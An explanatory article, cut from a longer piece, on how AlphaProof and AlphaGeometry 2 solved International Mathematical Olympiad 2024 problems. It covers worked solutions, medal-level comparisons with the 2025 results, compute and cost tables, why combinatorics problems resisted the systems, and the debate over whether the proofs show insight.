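The proof depends on remainders after division by ab + 1, a number that does not appear in the problem. Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, remarks that no solution avoids it. If a = 2 and b = 3, then ab + 1 = 7. For n = 5, the two expressions are 35 and 245, whose greatest common divisor is 35, a multiple of 7. For n = 6, they are 67 and 731, which have no common factor above 1. Because the remainders of powers of 2 and 3 after division by 7 repeat every six steps, the greatest common divisor is a multiple of 7 for n = 5, 11, 17 and so on, but not for n = 6, 12, 18 and so on, so it never becomes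 constant.

The general argument uses the same two kinds of n. The number ab + 1 shares no factor with a or b, so by Euler's theorem there is a number k such that aᵏ and bᵏ both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by ab + 1. Any multiple of k also works.

1. Choose a large n that is one less than a multiple of k. Then a(aⁿ + b) = aⁿ⁺¹ + ab leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab, which is 0. Since a has no factor in common with ab + 1, it follows that ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b. In the same way it divides bⁿ + a, so it divides g.
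2. Now choose a large n that is a multiple of k. The greatest common divisor is still g, so ab + 1 must divide aⁿ + b. But aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b, so ab + 1 divides b + 1. A positive number cannot have a divisor larger than itself, so a = 1. The same reasoning with bⁿ + a gives b = 1.

AlphaProof found this argument but wrote it in reverse order. It first showed that the answer follows if ab + 1 divides g, and then proved that ab + 1 does divide g. In Wieser's discussion, Jireh Loreaux noted that AlphaProof's proofs often use `suffices`, a tactic suited to working backwards. The prover states a new fact, then must derive the original goal from it and prove the fact itself. The hard part of Problem 2 was thinking of ab + 1.

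### Problem 4: AlphaGeometry 2

Problem 4 asks for a proof that two angles in a figure built from a triangle and its inscribed circle add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 solved it within 19 seconds of receiving the translated problem. The program combines a language model, which suggests extra points to draw, with a symbolic engine that works out what follows from the figure. It added a point E on the line from the corner B through the centre of the inscribed circle, so that the angle AEB is 90°. The new point creates several pairs of similar triangles, from which the result follows. Before the contest, the program could solve 83% of the Olympiad geometry problems of the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor. AlphaGeometry 2 does not use Lean. Its own language cannot express inequalities or figures with a variable number of points, among other things, according to the paper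 by Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues that Myers quotes in Wieser's discussion.

### Problem 6: at most two values

Problem 6 was the hardest of the contest. Google DeepMind counts five contestants who solved it, while Krywko gives six. It concerns functions f that take a rational number to a rational number. Such a function is "aquaesulian", after the Roman name for Bath, if for every x and y at least one of these equations holds:

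f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y

f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

Different pairs (x, y) may satisfy different equations. The task is to prove that there is a number c such that, for every aquaesulian function, the sum f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values as r ranges over the rationals, and to find the smallest such c.

The smallest c is 2. Proving this requires a function for which f(r) + f(−r) takes two values, which rules out a smaller c, and an argument that no function gives more than two.

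The Lean statement uses a Mathlib function to count the elements of a set. By convention, this function returns 0 for an infinite set, so an aquaesulian function with infinitely many values would have appeared to have none. The translators prevented this by also requiring the set of values to be finite.

**A function with two values.** The simplest aquaesulian function, f(x) = x, gives f(r) + f(−r) = 0 for every r, which is only one value. A function that gives two is

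f(x) = 2⌈x⌉ − x,

where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to an integer. The terms −r and +r cancel in the sum, and rounding −r up gives the same result as rounding r down and changing the sign. Therefore

f(r) + f(−r) = 2⌈r⌉ + 2⌈−r⌉ = 2(⌈r⌉ − ⌊r⌋).

The sum f(r) + f(−r) is 0 if r is an integer and 2 if it is not. For example, f(0.5) = 1.5 and f(−0.5) = 0.5, which add up to 2.

The remaining step is to check that this function is aquaesulian. Substituting the formula simplifies the first equation to ⌈x⌉ − ⌈y⌉ = ⌈x − y⌉ and the second to ⌈x⌉ − ⌈y⌉ = ⌊x − y⌋. Rounding up adds less than 1 to each of x and y, so ⌈x⌉ − ⌈y⌉ is an integer that differs from x − y by less than 1. The only such integers are ⌈x − y⌉ and ⌊x − y⌋, so for every x and y, at least one of the two equations holds.

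Myers used a mirror image of this function in his own Lean proof, in the Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q6*. His function is f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, the integer part of x minus its fractional part, and f(x) + f(−x) takes only the values 0 and −2.

Myers's proof that there cannot be three follows one of the official solutions, as do the steps below. The steps use only addition and subtraction, so this half of the result holds for many number systems besides the rationals.

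1. If y = x, the two equations are the same, so f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x) for every x.
2. The function never takes the same value twice. Suppose f(p) = f(q) = s. With x = p and y = q, the condition says that f(p + s) = q + s or f(q + s) = p + s. But by step 1, f(p + s) = p + s and f(q + s) = q + s. In either case, p = q.
3. With x = y = 0, the condition gives f(f(0)) = f(0), so by step 2, f(0) = 0.
4. With y = −f(x), the condition says that f(x + f(y)) = 0 or f(0) = x + f(y). By steps 2 and 3, both mean that x + f(y) = 0. Therefore f(−f(x)) = −x.

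Step 4 shows that every number is a value of f, and that −f(−x) is the number that f sends to x. Therefore f(x) + f(−x) is the difference between f(x) and the number that f sends to x.

Now suppose this quantity is u at some x and a different number v at some y. Let a be the number that f sends to x, and b the number that f sends to y. Then

f(a) = x, f(x) = a + u, f(b) = y, f(y) = b + v.

5. Apply the condition to x and b. It says that f(x + y) = a + b + u or f(a + b + u) = x + y. Applied to a and y, it says that f(x + y) = a + b + v or f(a + b + v) = x + y. By step 2, f cannot send both a + b + u and a + b + v to x + y. So f(x + y) is either a + b + u or a + b + v.
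6. Suppose it is a + b + v. By step 4, f(−a − u) = −x. Apply the condition to x + y and −a − u. It says that f(y) = b + v − u or f(b + v − u) = y. Since f(y) = b + v, the first possibility means that u = 0. Since f(b) = y, the second means that u = v, which is excluded. So u = 0.
7. If f(x + y) is a + b + u instead, the same argument with x and y exchanged gives v = 0.

Of any two different values, then, one must be 0. There can be at most one other value, which makes two in all.

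AlphaProof proved the bound in a different way, by applying the condition again and again and working through a long series of cases.

Problem 6 also shows that AlphaProof could not have found the right answer just by ruling out guesses with simple counterexamples. The guess c = 0 fails because f(x) = x gives one value of f(r) + f(−r). Rejecting c = 1 takes a function that gives two values, which is half of the solution, and rejecting c = 3 or anything larger takes a proof that a smaller limit works, which requires the other half. Several numbers could therefore remain candidates until AlphaProof had nearly solved the problem.

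### What "silver-medal level" means

In 2024, contestants with at least 29 points won gold medals, and those with 22 to 28 won silver. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points, the top of the silver range. Only the 58 gold medallists, about 10% of the field, did better. One more point, for partial progress on either combinatorics problem, would have brought the score to the gold threshold.

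AlphaProof's own three problems were worth 21 points, a bronze-medal score one point short of silver. *Move Over, Mathematicians, Here Comes AlphaProof* (2024) reports 123 silver and 145 bronze medallists. The 181 contestants who won gold or silver, 30% of the field, scored higher than AlphaProof alone.

Including AlphaGeometry 2 in the score is reasonable when comparing a whole system with a student, since contestants have to solve geometry problems too. For judging what reinforcement learning in Lean achieved, 21 is the better figure, though even that includes help from Gemini with the answers. Myers suggested that AlphaProof could call on AlphaGeometry for geometry problems, or for geometric steps within other problems. The two programs would then act as one system, and people would not have to choose which program gets each problem.

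The time limit is a bigger problem for the comparison. Google DeepMind's programs solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others, while a contest session lasts 4.5 hours. Buzzard raised this within minutes of the announcement, asking whether anyone can claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem. He expected that, given three days, the students would also have solved far more problems.

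Wieser joked in reply that a medal probably has other requirements too, such as being human and under 20, whereas Google was 25. He thus conceded that the programs had not earned a medal in the ordinary sense. Buzzard added that the result was far ahead of those of earlier systems and congratulated the team.

The published times limit the possible score under contest conditions. AlphaGeometry 2 would have earned its 7 points easily. At least one of AlphaProof's problems took far longer than a session, so AlphaProof could have solved at most two in time.

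| What counts | Points | Medal in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs, no time limit | 28 | Silver |
| AlphaProof alone, no time limit | 21 | Bronze |
| Both programs, contest sessions only | 7 to 21 | Bronze at best |

One could answer Buzzard that hours mean little for a computer, since more chips can do the same work in less time. Three days is 16 times as long as one session, so if the work divided perfectly, 16 times as many chips would have brought the slowest problem within the limit. But each round of test-time training builds on the last, so extra chips may not help that much.

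Luigi Massacci said in the discussion that Google can do far more computation in a given number of hours than a mathematician with a laptop. Neither three days nor 4.5 hours means much without knowing how many machines were running. The mathematician Terence Tao also noted how much computation each problem took, and he contrasted the two programs with NuminaMath, a model that had just won a prize for solving regional competition problems with numerical answers. NuminaMath's problems were easier and needed no proofs, but it ran without human help and used orders of magnitude less computing power.

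Translating the problems by hand also gave the system outside help, but the answers were left blank, so the translations of Problems 1, 2 and 6 added little mathematics to the original wording. The system had to find the number ab + 1 and the function with two values itself. Hand translation mainly removed the risk of a mistranslation.

AlphaProof also had Mathlib and automated tactics, while contestants work with pen and paper. But contestants can skip steps that any grader would accept.

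### The 2025 Olympiad

A year later, the conditions were much closer to those the students faced. Google DeepMind (2025) entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general language model, instead of AlphaProof. The company had already tested a Gemini-based system on the 2024 problems, working in ordinary language. It called those results promising but gave no score.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
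|---|---|---|
| Problems | Translated by experts | Official wording |
| Proofs | Formal, then explained by experts | Ordinary mathematical prose |
| Time | Up to three days | 4.5-hour sessions |
| Grading | Gowers and Myers, after a machine check | Olympiad graders |
| Score | 28 (silver range) | 35 (gold range) |

The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 2025 score and said the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. The 2025 result removes most of the objections to the 2024 comparison. But the proofs were no longer checked by machine, so people had to read them to check whether they were correct.

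OpenAI also reached a gold-medal score in 2025, solving five of the six problems. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with three of the researchers, attributes this to general-purpose techniques, including ways of using more computation while the model works on a problem. Harmonic's Aristotle, a formal prover, solved the same number that year with proofs in Lean.

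The 2025 language models scored higher than AlphaProof, but this doesn't show that they could solve harder problems. Epoch AI notes in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* that they solved five problems but not the hardest one. AlphaProof's best result was on a problem rated 40 on MOHS, a scale of Olympiad difficulty, which counts as hard. The five problems the language models solved were easier, so the 2025 contest provided little evidence of whether they could match that result.

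## Compute and problem type: what more search bought and what stayed unsolved

The 2024 contest had only six problems, too few to show how AlphaProof's success depends on the subject or the amount of computation. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues gives results on two larger Lean benchmarks. One, formal-imo, contains past Olympiad problems, and the other contains Putnam problems. The team tested the system with four compute budgets per problem, from 2 TPU-minutes to 500 TPU-days. A TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day, so many chips running in parallel can complete 500 TPU-days of work in far less than 500 days.

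### Olympiad problems

| Budget per problem | Method | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | Search and test-time training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | Search and test-time training | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The gains at each step, in percentage points, were:

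| Step | Increase in compute | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours | 360 times | 8.3 | 22.7 | 2.3 |
| 12 TPU-hours to 50 TPU-days | 100 times | 14.8 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| 50 to 500 TPU-days | 10 times | 4.7 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| All three | 360,000 times | 27.8 | 37.1 | 9.1 |

Only the first step measures the effect of a longer search alone, because AlphaProof also trained on variants at the two largest budgets.

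The steps differ so much in size that the gains are easier to compare per tenfold increase in compute (a 360-fold increase is about 2.6 tenfold increases). Number theory gained 8.9 points per tenfold increase at the first step, then 4.5 and 5.4. Algebra gained 3.2, 7.4 and 4.7. Number theory therefore benefited most from plain search, while algebra improved faster once test-time training began.

Combinatorics results improved by 0.9, 2.1 and 2.7 percentage points with successive tenfold increases in compute. They were still improving at the largest budget, but very slowly. At 2.7 points per tenfold increase, going from 20.3% to 50% would take eleven more.

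Part of the contrast comes from the low starting point in combinatorics, where the solve rate grew by a factor of 1.8, slightly more than the 1.6 in algebra. The reduction in unsolved problems is a fairer comparison. Going from 2 TPU-minutes to the largest budget cut the number of unsolved problems by 60% in number theory and by half in algebra, but by only 10% in combinatorics.

The last step also shows how much compute each additional solution required by then. In combinatorics, 82.4% of the problems were still unsolved at 50 TPU-days. The next 450 TPU-days per problem brought proofs for another 2.7% of all combinatorics problems, about one in 30 of those tried. If every unsolved problem used all 450, each new solution took about 13,700 TPU-days. The same calculation gives 3,100 TPU-days in algebra and 2,500 in number theory.

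The supplement does not give the number of problems in each subject, but the two highest combinatorics solve rates are consistent with 13 and 15 solutions out of 74. If that is right, the final tenfold increase in compute solved only two more combinatorics problems.

### Putnam problems

| Budget per problem | Algebra | Analysis | Geometry | Linear algebra | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
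| 2 TPU-minutes | 26.9% | 40.1% | 4.3% | 16.5% | 27.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 41.2% | 43.0% | 39.5% | 16.7% | 39.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | 48.7% | 51.8% | 30.0% | 27.8% | 57.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | 61.5% | 64.3% | 35.0% | 38.9% | 66.7% |

Linear algebra is the clearest case in which a longer search did not help. With 360 times as much compute, the solve rate rose by only 0.2 points. It then rose by 11.1 points at each of the next two larger budgets. This would be expected if the network seldom generated the tactics these proofs need and training on variants made those tactics more likely. However, the rates are consistent with a set of only 18 problems, in which case each 11.1-point gain would be two problems, and the larger budgets also allowed far more search.

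The solve rate on geometry rose from 4.3% to 39.5% with more search, fell to 30.0% when test-time training began, and recovered only to 35.0%. The last two figures are consistent with 6 and 7 problems solved out of 20, so the fall would be about two problems, which chance could easily explain. Training on variants also changes the network, so AlphaProof may sometimes miss a proof that the original network would have found.

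Lean can express these geometry problems with coordinates and distances. In Problem A2 of 1996, for example, two circles of radius 1 and 3 have centres 10 apart, and the task is to find all midpoints of segments from one circle to the other. AlphaProof proved that these midpoints form a ring. The table has no combinatorics column, so almost all the evidence on combinatorics comes from the Olympiad problems.

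### Compute and cost

Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement gave no hardware figures. Kripner and Straka later collected the published figures to compare AlphaProof with their own prover. The table adds a rough cost for each.

| Work | TPU-days | Cost at $2.20 per TPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the training problems into Lean | 100,000 | $5.3 million |
| Main reinforcement learning | 80,000 | $4.2 million |
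| One problem at the largest test-time budget | 500 | $26,400 |
| One problem at the larger search-only budget | 0.5 | $26 |

The assumed price is close to a 2026 figure of about $60 for 27.5 TPU-hours of AlphaProof's work. Google's costs may be lower, and 2024 prices may have differed. The estimates leave out staff, failed experiments and the ordinary processors that run Lean.

Translation took more compute than the main reinforcement learning, averaging 108 TPU-seconds for each of the 80 million statements, compared with 86. If the reinforcement learning took four weeks, it used about 2,900 chips continuously.

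Kripner and Straka also list 10 TPU-days for AlphaProof's initial training on text and code, which looks too low. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. For 3 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, one pass through the data would take 68 TPU-days at the chip's peak speed. AlphaProof's split between encoder and decoder might halve that, but the network also saw its data many times. Any error would matter little to the total, because even 50 passes would take about 3,400 TPU-days, which is small next to 80,000.

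According to Kripner and Straka's conversion, AlphaProof's reinforcement learning alone used about 190 times as much computation as the whole training of HyperTree Proof Search, Meta's 2022 prover. AlphaProof's reinforcement learning also used about 17,000 times as much as their own small prover, which solves 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems but is not strong enough for Olympiad or Putnam problems. These ratios are rough because the conversion assumes that every chip ran at full speed.

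At 500 TPU-days each, test-time training on 160 problems uses as much compute as all of the main reinforcement learning.

The总 compute used in the contest is unknown because Google DeepMind published neither the number of chips nor the compute used on the two problems AlphaProof failed to solve. If the slowest problem used 500 TPU-days over three days, it needed about 167 chips. If all five non-geometry problems used that much, the contest run cost about $132,000. The actual cost could be well above or below this, since AlphaProof also had to test many candidate answers.

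For comparison, *Eureka* reports an average cost of $2.56 per problem on the 2026 Olympiad, including failed attempts. That is the price of a language model's tokens rather than of chips, but the gap in cost is far too large for that difference to explain.

### Problem 3: a sequence that counts its own terms

Problem 3 starts with any finite list of positive integers. Each later term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. For example, if the list starts with 2, 2, the next term is 2, because 2 has appeared twice. The term after that is 3, because 2 has now appeared three times. Next comes 1, because 3 has appeared once. The sequence continues

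2, 2, 2, 3, **1**, 1, **2**, 4, **1**, 3, **2**, 5, **1**, 4, **2**, 6, **1**, 5, **2**, 7, …

From the fifth term on, every second term (in bold) follows the pattern 1, 2, 1, 2. The terms between them keep growing. The problem is to prove that, in every such sequence, either the terms in odd positions or those in even positions eventually repeat in a cycle.

One proof goes roughly as follows:

1. The sequence contains infinitely many different numbers. If it did not, some number would appear infinitely often, and the terms that count its appearances would grow without limit. Each new number is followed by a 1, so 1 appears infinitely often.
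2. There is a number k such that 1, 2, …, k each appear infinitely often and every larger number appears only finitely often. In the example, k = 2.
3. From some point on, small terms (at most k) alternate with large ones. A small number has already appeared many times, so the term after it is large. A very large number appears at most k times, so the term after it is small.
4. Suppose a small number has just appeared for the cth time. The next term is c, and the one after that is the number of small numbers that have appeared at least c times. The next small term therefore depends only on how the counts of the small numbers compare with one another.
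5. These counts stay within a fixed distance of each other. There are only finitely many ways for them to compare, so some arrangement must come up again, and from there the small terms repeat.

Only eight contestants earned full marks on the problem. Steps 2 and 5 each need a substantial proof. The number k, the division into small and large terms, and the comparison of counts do not appear in the problem statement, so a solver has to notice them by trying examples.

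AlphaProof did not solve the problem. Thomas Hubert reportedly said in a talk that the team thought the system might be close to an intermediate result worth one point and let it run for an extra day, without success.

### Problem 5: the snail and the monsters

Problem 5 takes place on a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. A snail called Turbo starts in any cell of the first row and moves between cells that share a side. If Turbo meets a monster, the attempt ends and Turbo starts again from the first row, now knowing where that monster is. The task is to find the smallest n for which some strategy guarantees that Turbo reaches the last row by the nth attempt.

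Trying one column after another could take 2,023 attempts. The answer is 3.

Two attempts are not always enough. The first cell Turbo enters in the second row may hold a monster. On the next attempt Turbo has to cross the second row in a different column, and the first cell it enters in the third row may also hold a monster.

Three attempts are enough with the following strategy:

1. On the first attempt, walk along the second row until the monster there turns up.
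2. If this monster is not at either end of the row, go around it. The rest of its column is safe, and Turbo can reach the cell just below the monster from the left or the right. The third row has only one monster, so at most one of these detours fails. Turbo succeeds on the second or third attempt.
3. If the monster is at the left end, use the second attempt to walk down a staircase, starting in the second column and going one cell right, then one cell down, and so on. If Turbo meets no monster, it reaches the last row.
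4. If Turbo does meet one, every cell to its left in that row is safe. On the third attempt, follow the same staircase but step down into that row one column early. Then walk left to the first column and straight down, since the only monster in that column is in the second row.

The case with the first monster at the right end is a mirror image.

This solution uses no advanced mathematics, and about a third of the contestants got full marks, roughly as many as on Problem 2. In Lean, however, one has to define a path, what Turbo learns from an attempt, and a strategy that chooses the next path based on that knowledge. The lower bound is a claim about every possible strategy. Google DeepMind's team reportedly needed more than a day just to state the problem in Lean.

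AlphaProof made no progress on the proof for Problem 5, although the correct answer was apparently among its guesses. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread that Wieser started in November 2025, a reader reported that the system's guesses had included the correct answer to every problem that asked for one. As with Problem 6, however, the wrong guesses would have been hard to eliminate. Rejecting 2 requires the argument about the first two attempts, and rejecting 4 requires a strategy that always succeeds within three attempts.

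Andy Jiang had expected computers to have an advantage in combinatorics, since they can count cases and simulate games. In his 2024 discussion, Wieser replied that a simulation can suggest a strategy but proves nothing unless it covers everything an opponent could do. In Problem 5, that would mean checking 2023! arrangements of monsters. This number is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 2,023 and has thousands of digits.

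### Why combinatorics was harder

One explanation is that combinatorics problems are hard to state in Lean. *CombiBench* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) formalized 100 of them, including nearly all the Olympiad combinatorics problems since 2000. Although the team had at least a year's experience with Lean, almost every Olympiad problem took more than three hours to state, and some took more than eight. More than a quarter of the statements are over 20 lines long, and the longest, for a game in which two players build bridges between islands, has 67 lines. No statement in miniF2F, which contains no combinatorics, is longer than 15 lines.

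The difficulty of stating problems in Lean cannot explain both contest failures, though, since Joseph Myers thought Problem 3 was easy to state. Wieser's team did not release its Lean versions of the problems, so outsiders cannot check whether the way it stated Problem 5 made a proof harder to find.

A second explanation is that Mathlib has too few theorems on the subject, so a prover has to prove basic facts itself. Myers's Lean proofs support this. His proof of Problem 5, finished in November 2024, was longer than any Olympiad proof then in the two main public collections, and the work led to three proposed additions to Mathlib. His proof of Problem 3, a month later, was even longer. A tactic-by-tactic search has many more chances to go wrong in a long formal proof, even if the argument on paper is short.

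*Eureka* offers indirect evidence from another subject, graduate-level probability. On one benchmark, its prover solved 97.4% of the problems that could be stated with Mathlib or a few shared definitions, and 72.3% of those that had to assume the properties of objects missing from Mathlib. The missing definitions probably account for some of the gap, but those problems may also involve harder mathematics.

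AlphaProof may also have had too few good combinatorics problems to learn from, especially if the formalizer often mistranslated them. Google DeepMind has not published what share of its training statements were combinatorics problems, but public collections had few. Liu and colleagues found none in miniF2F and put their share of PutnamBench at 4.4%.

AlphaProof's way of choosing training problems could have made a shortage of combinatorics problems worse. Kripner and Straka write that a statement the prover has never proved gets less weight after a set number of attempts (8 in the supplement). The largest of the first eight searches has about 750 simulations. If combinatorics proofs usually needed more than that, training would have shifted away from combinatorics early on. This is only a possible mechanism, because no published results show how the weights changed over time.

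The remaining explanation is that combinatorics more often requires the solver to invent something. In Problem 6, which AlphaProof solved, the prover could make progress by applying the given equations repeatedly. Problem 3 has no such equations, and Problem 5 requires a whole strategy.

A combinatorics problem that AlphaProof did solve fits this explanation. Problem A2 of the 2002 Putnam is to prove that, among any five points on a sphere, some four lie in the same hemisphere, including its edge. The usual solution is to draw a great circle through two of the points. At least two of the other three must lie in one of the two hemispheres it bounds, and the first two are on the edge of both.

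AlphaProof found an algebraic version of this argument. It put two of the points into a 3 × 3 matrix and filled the last row with zeros. The determinant is therefore 0, so some nonzero vector is perpendicular to both points. AlphaProof then checked which side of the corresponding plane each of the other three points could lie on. This reduces the problem to linear algebra and a handful of cases, for which Lean has good tools, whereas Problems 3 and 5 have no such short translation.

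Results outside Lean also suggest that the ideas themselves were a large part of the difficulty, because neither Lean statements nor Mathlib can explain failures there. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark for Olympiad combinatorics in ordinary language, notes that no model received credit on Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad, even though several systems reached gold-medal level. Language models of early 2025 also made no progress on the snail problem in English, even with the answer supplied.

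The evidence best supports two causes for the contest failures: the need to invent an argument and the length of that argument in Lean. A shortage of training problems is plausible but untested. Testing it would require training the same prover on more combinatorics problems and seeing whether the gap closes.

### Combinatorics in later provers

In early 2025, other provers were very weak at combinatorics. Liu and colleagues gave each model 16 attempts at each of 100 problems. The best, Kimina-Prover Preview, solved seven, although it could solve 80.7% of miniF2F. Three smaller provers solved none. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model, solved four when the statement included the answer and three when it did not. The set includes ten easy school exercises and 42 textbook problems, so even the best model failed on many problems well below Olympiad level.

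Some of the successes came from brute force. One exercise is to count the ways to choose three numbers from 1 to 20 with no two consecutive. Gemini used Lean to check all 1,140 sets of three and count the 816 that qualify. This works for small, fixed numbers, but not for an infinite sequence or Turbo's board.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) did somewhat better, solving 12 of the 77 problems that ran on its version of Lean, with the answers supplied. Its developers had trained it mainly on algebra and number theory, so some of that training carried over to these problems.

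By late 2026, according to *Eureka*, HOA, AxiomProver and EasyProver had each proved all six problems of that year's Olympiad in Lean. HOA, which uses the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, also proved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, including the few in combinatorics. Lean itself therefore did not prevent systems from solving contest combinatorics, although Mathlib had also grown since 2024.

Some provers still struggled with the hardest problems. *Eureka*'s own system solved five of the six problems from 2025 but missed the combinatorics problem on which the language models had received no credit. It had no time limit and could restart from saved work after a failed run.

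## What the proofs show about insight and learning

A reader can judge from the Lean code whether AlphaProof's contest proofs contain ideas. Finding out whether reinforcement learning taught the network something it had lacked requires comparing the network before and after that training. The two questions are separate, though easy to confuse. A network could learn a great deal and still write dull proofs, or write an inspired proof using only what it had absorbed from human text.

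### Strange proofs that work

Experienced Lean users read the published code within hours and commented on it in the discussion that Wieser started. Floris van Doorn called the proofs "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing".

AlphaProof's proof of Problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2. The claim in Problem 2 has nothing to do with 12, so AlphaProof solves the entire problem in the case for 0, and the inductive step only requires proving the claim from itself. AlphaProof could have finished that step with `assumption`, the tactic for a goal that is already among the assumptions, but it used `congr 26`, a tactic for matching up the parts of two expressions.

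The notation is also odd. Where a person would write `u (-a)`, AlphaProof wrote `u<|@@↑(( (-a )))`, and the extra symbols do nothing. Jireh Loreaux saw notation in the proofs that was new to him, but he was also impressed by how much some single steps achieved. Some calls to `nlinarith` included a list of helpful facts, some of which AlphaProof had proved inline with another tactic.

Kevin Lacker compared the pointless steps to the moves that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, wasted when it was winning. AlphaGo wasted moves because a win by one point counted as much as a win by twenty. The comparison is not exact, because AlphaProof's value appears to count the tactics still needed, which somewhat favors short proofs, but a single wasted tactic adds only one to that count.

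Kripner and Straka measured how common such waste is in their own prover. Their program deletes one tactic at a time, checks whether the rest of the proof still works, and starts again after every successful deletion. In a typical training run, it could shorten 59% of the proofs with more than one tactic. One proof of x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) shrank from 30 tactics to three. The original used facts about sines and cosines, which do not occur in the equation.

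Joseph Myers suggested that AlphaProof might have learned to add harmless clutter to its proofs where it needed more computation. Language models sometimes give better answers when they first write filler text, apparently because the extra words allow more computation before the answer. If Myers is right, the clutter would mark the steps that were hard for AlphaProof.

This could work within a single tactic, which the network writes one token at a time. It is less plausible for a whole wasted tactic. Kripner and Straka's network, for instance, reads only the current proof state before it writes the next tactic, so earlier clutter can help only by changing that state. One could test Myers's idea by blocking the clutter and checking whether the prover solves fewer problems.

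None of this makes the proofs wrong or useless. Kim Morrison pointed out that mathematicians often wonder whether some smaller statement is true before they build on it. A reliable "yes" would help them even if nobody could follow the proof.

### Grinding or invention?

The proof of Problem 6 is the main evidence in the dispute over AlphaProof's creativity. In the half of the proof showing that f(r) + f(−r) takes at most two values, AlphaProof worked through a long list of cases, apparently without establishing any general property of f. A human solver would typically begin by showing that f never takes the same value twice, which makes the later steps easier and helps explain why the result is true.

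On this evidence, one can describe the proof as grinding. AlphaProof could keep applying the same condition and had enough computing power to follow every branch to its end. Its training also did little to encourage a better proof, since Lean accepts tedious proofs as well as illuminating ones.

Deleting the wasted steps from AlphaProof's proof of Problem 6 would shorten its list of cases but would not add a new idea. Jason Rute thought language models could already make such proofs more readable, but Jason Gross warned that improving a proof can be as hard as finding one. His example was a brute-force proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰. Shortening it to the length of the real proof would be about as hard as proving the theorem.

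Timothy Gowers, who graded the solutions, took a more favourable view. In its announcement, Google DeepMind quotes him as finding it "very impressive" that the program could produce "a non-obvious construction like this", but does not identify the construction. The most likely candidate is the function in Problem 6 for which f(r) + f(−r) takes two values, though he could also have meant the point that AlphaGeometry 2 added in Problem 4. The company chose the quotation to announce its own work, but Gowers knew how contestants approach such problems.

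If Gowers meant the function, the two judgements can both be right, because they concern different parts of the same solution. Working through cases can show that no function gives three values, but it does not produce a function that gives two. The prover has to write down a complete formula for that function before Lean can check it.

Whether finding the formula was creative depends partly on how many functions AlphaProof tried first. The announcement does not give that number, and readers cannot infer it from the proof, which would be the same whether the system succeeded on its fifth attempt or its five-millionth. People also try many examples before one works, but a mathematician who needed millions would get little credit for insight.

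Problem 2 is a similar case on a smaller scale. Its one real idea is the number ab + 1, which a solver could find in a fairly ordinary way, by looking for a number that shares no factor with a or b. In an informal test in 2025, neither OpenAI's o4-mini-high nor Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem in about a dozen attempts. When given ab + 1 as a hint, Gemini made no use of it, but o4-mini-high wrote a valid proof in English, which suggests that finding the number was most of the difficulty, at least for o4-mini-high.

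Kevin Buzzard was sceptical for another reason. He argued that all Olympiad problems yield to a small, well-defined list of techniques, so even the solution to a new problem combines familiar methods. That is equally true of the students' solutions. Buzzard also admitted that his standard was impossible to meet. If a program proves a known theorem, its training data may include the proof, and if it solves a new contest problem, its training data probably includes the techniques. The only other option at the time was to ask for a proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis, a demand he called ridiculous.

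Myers proposed a more practical test: running the system on unsolved problems with elementary statements and recording everything it proved along the way. Mathematicians could then compare this with the partial results people had already found. Even if the system solved none of the problems, the comparison would show which ideas it reached by itself and which it missed.

### The case that reinforcement learning added something

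The argument that AlphaProof learned new skills from its own practice has three premises:

1. The network saw few human proofs in Lean.
2. It then trained on a much larger number of proofs that it had found itself.
3. Afterwards it solved new problems that earlier provers could not.

If the human proofs were too few to explain the new ability, the practice must have supplied the rest.

The first premise is true of formal proofs. Even in 2026, Kripner and Straka put Mathlib at only about 255,000 proofs. But AlphaProof started from a pre-trained language model, whose training data could have included many Olympiad techniques in ordinary mathematical writing.

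People also decided which statements were worth proving, because AlphaProof practised on translated human problems. Andy Jiang contrasted this with a purer version of AlphaZero's approach, in which a program would receive only the Lean library and have to invent its own theorems. He thought AlphaProof's method was probably easier, but less likely to carry over to other kinds of mathematics.

The second premise is the least controversial, since it only describes the training method. The odd notation is some evidence of how far this training changed the network. Morrison took it as a sign that AlphaProof was more like AlphaZero playing against Lean than like a language model trained on human proofs. Nobody writes `@@↑` in front of a minus sign in Mathlib, so AlphaProof is unlikely to have copied the habit. The network probably produced it by chance in a proof that Lean accepted, and training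 reinforced it. The notation shows that practice changed the network's style, but not that the network gained a new mathematical skill.

The third premise is also true, but it does not show that reinforcement learning was the cause. AlphaProof also had more computing power than earlier provers, a larger Mathlib and help from Gemini with the answers. It trained on variants of the contest problems too, a different kind of reinforcement learning from the weeks of practice beforehand.

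### Did practice only bring out what was already there?

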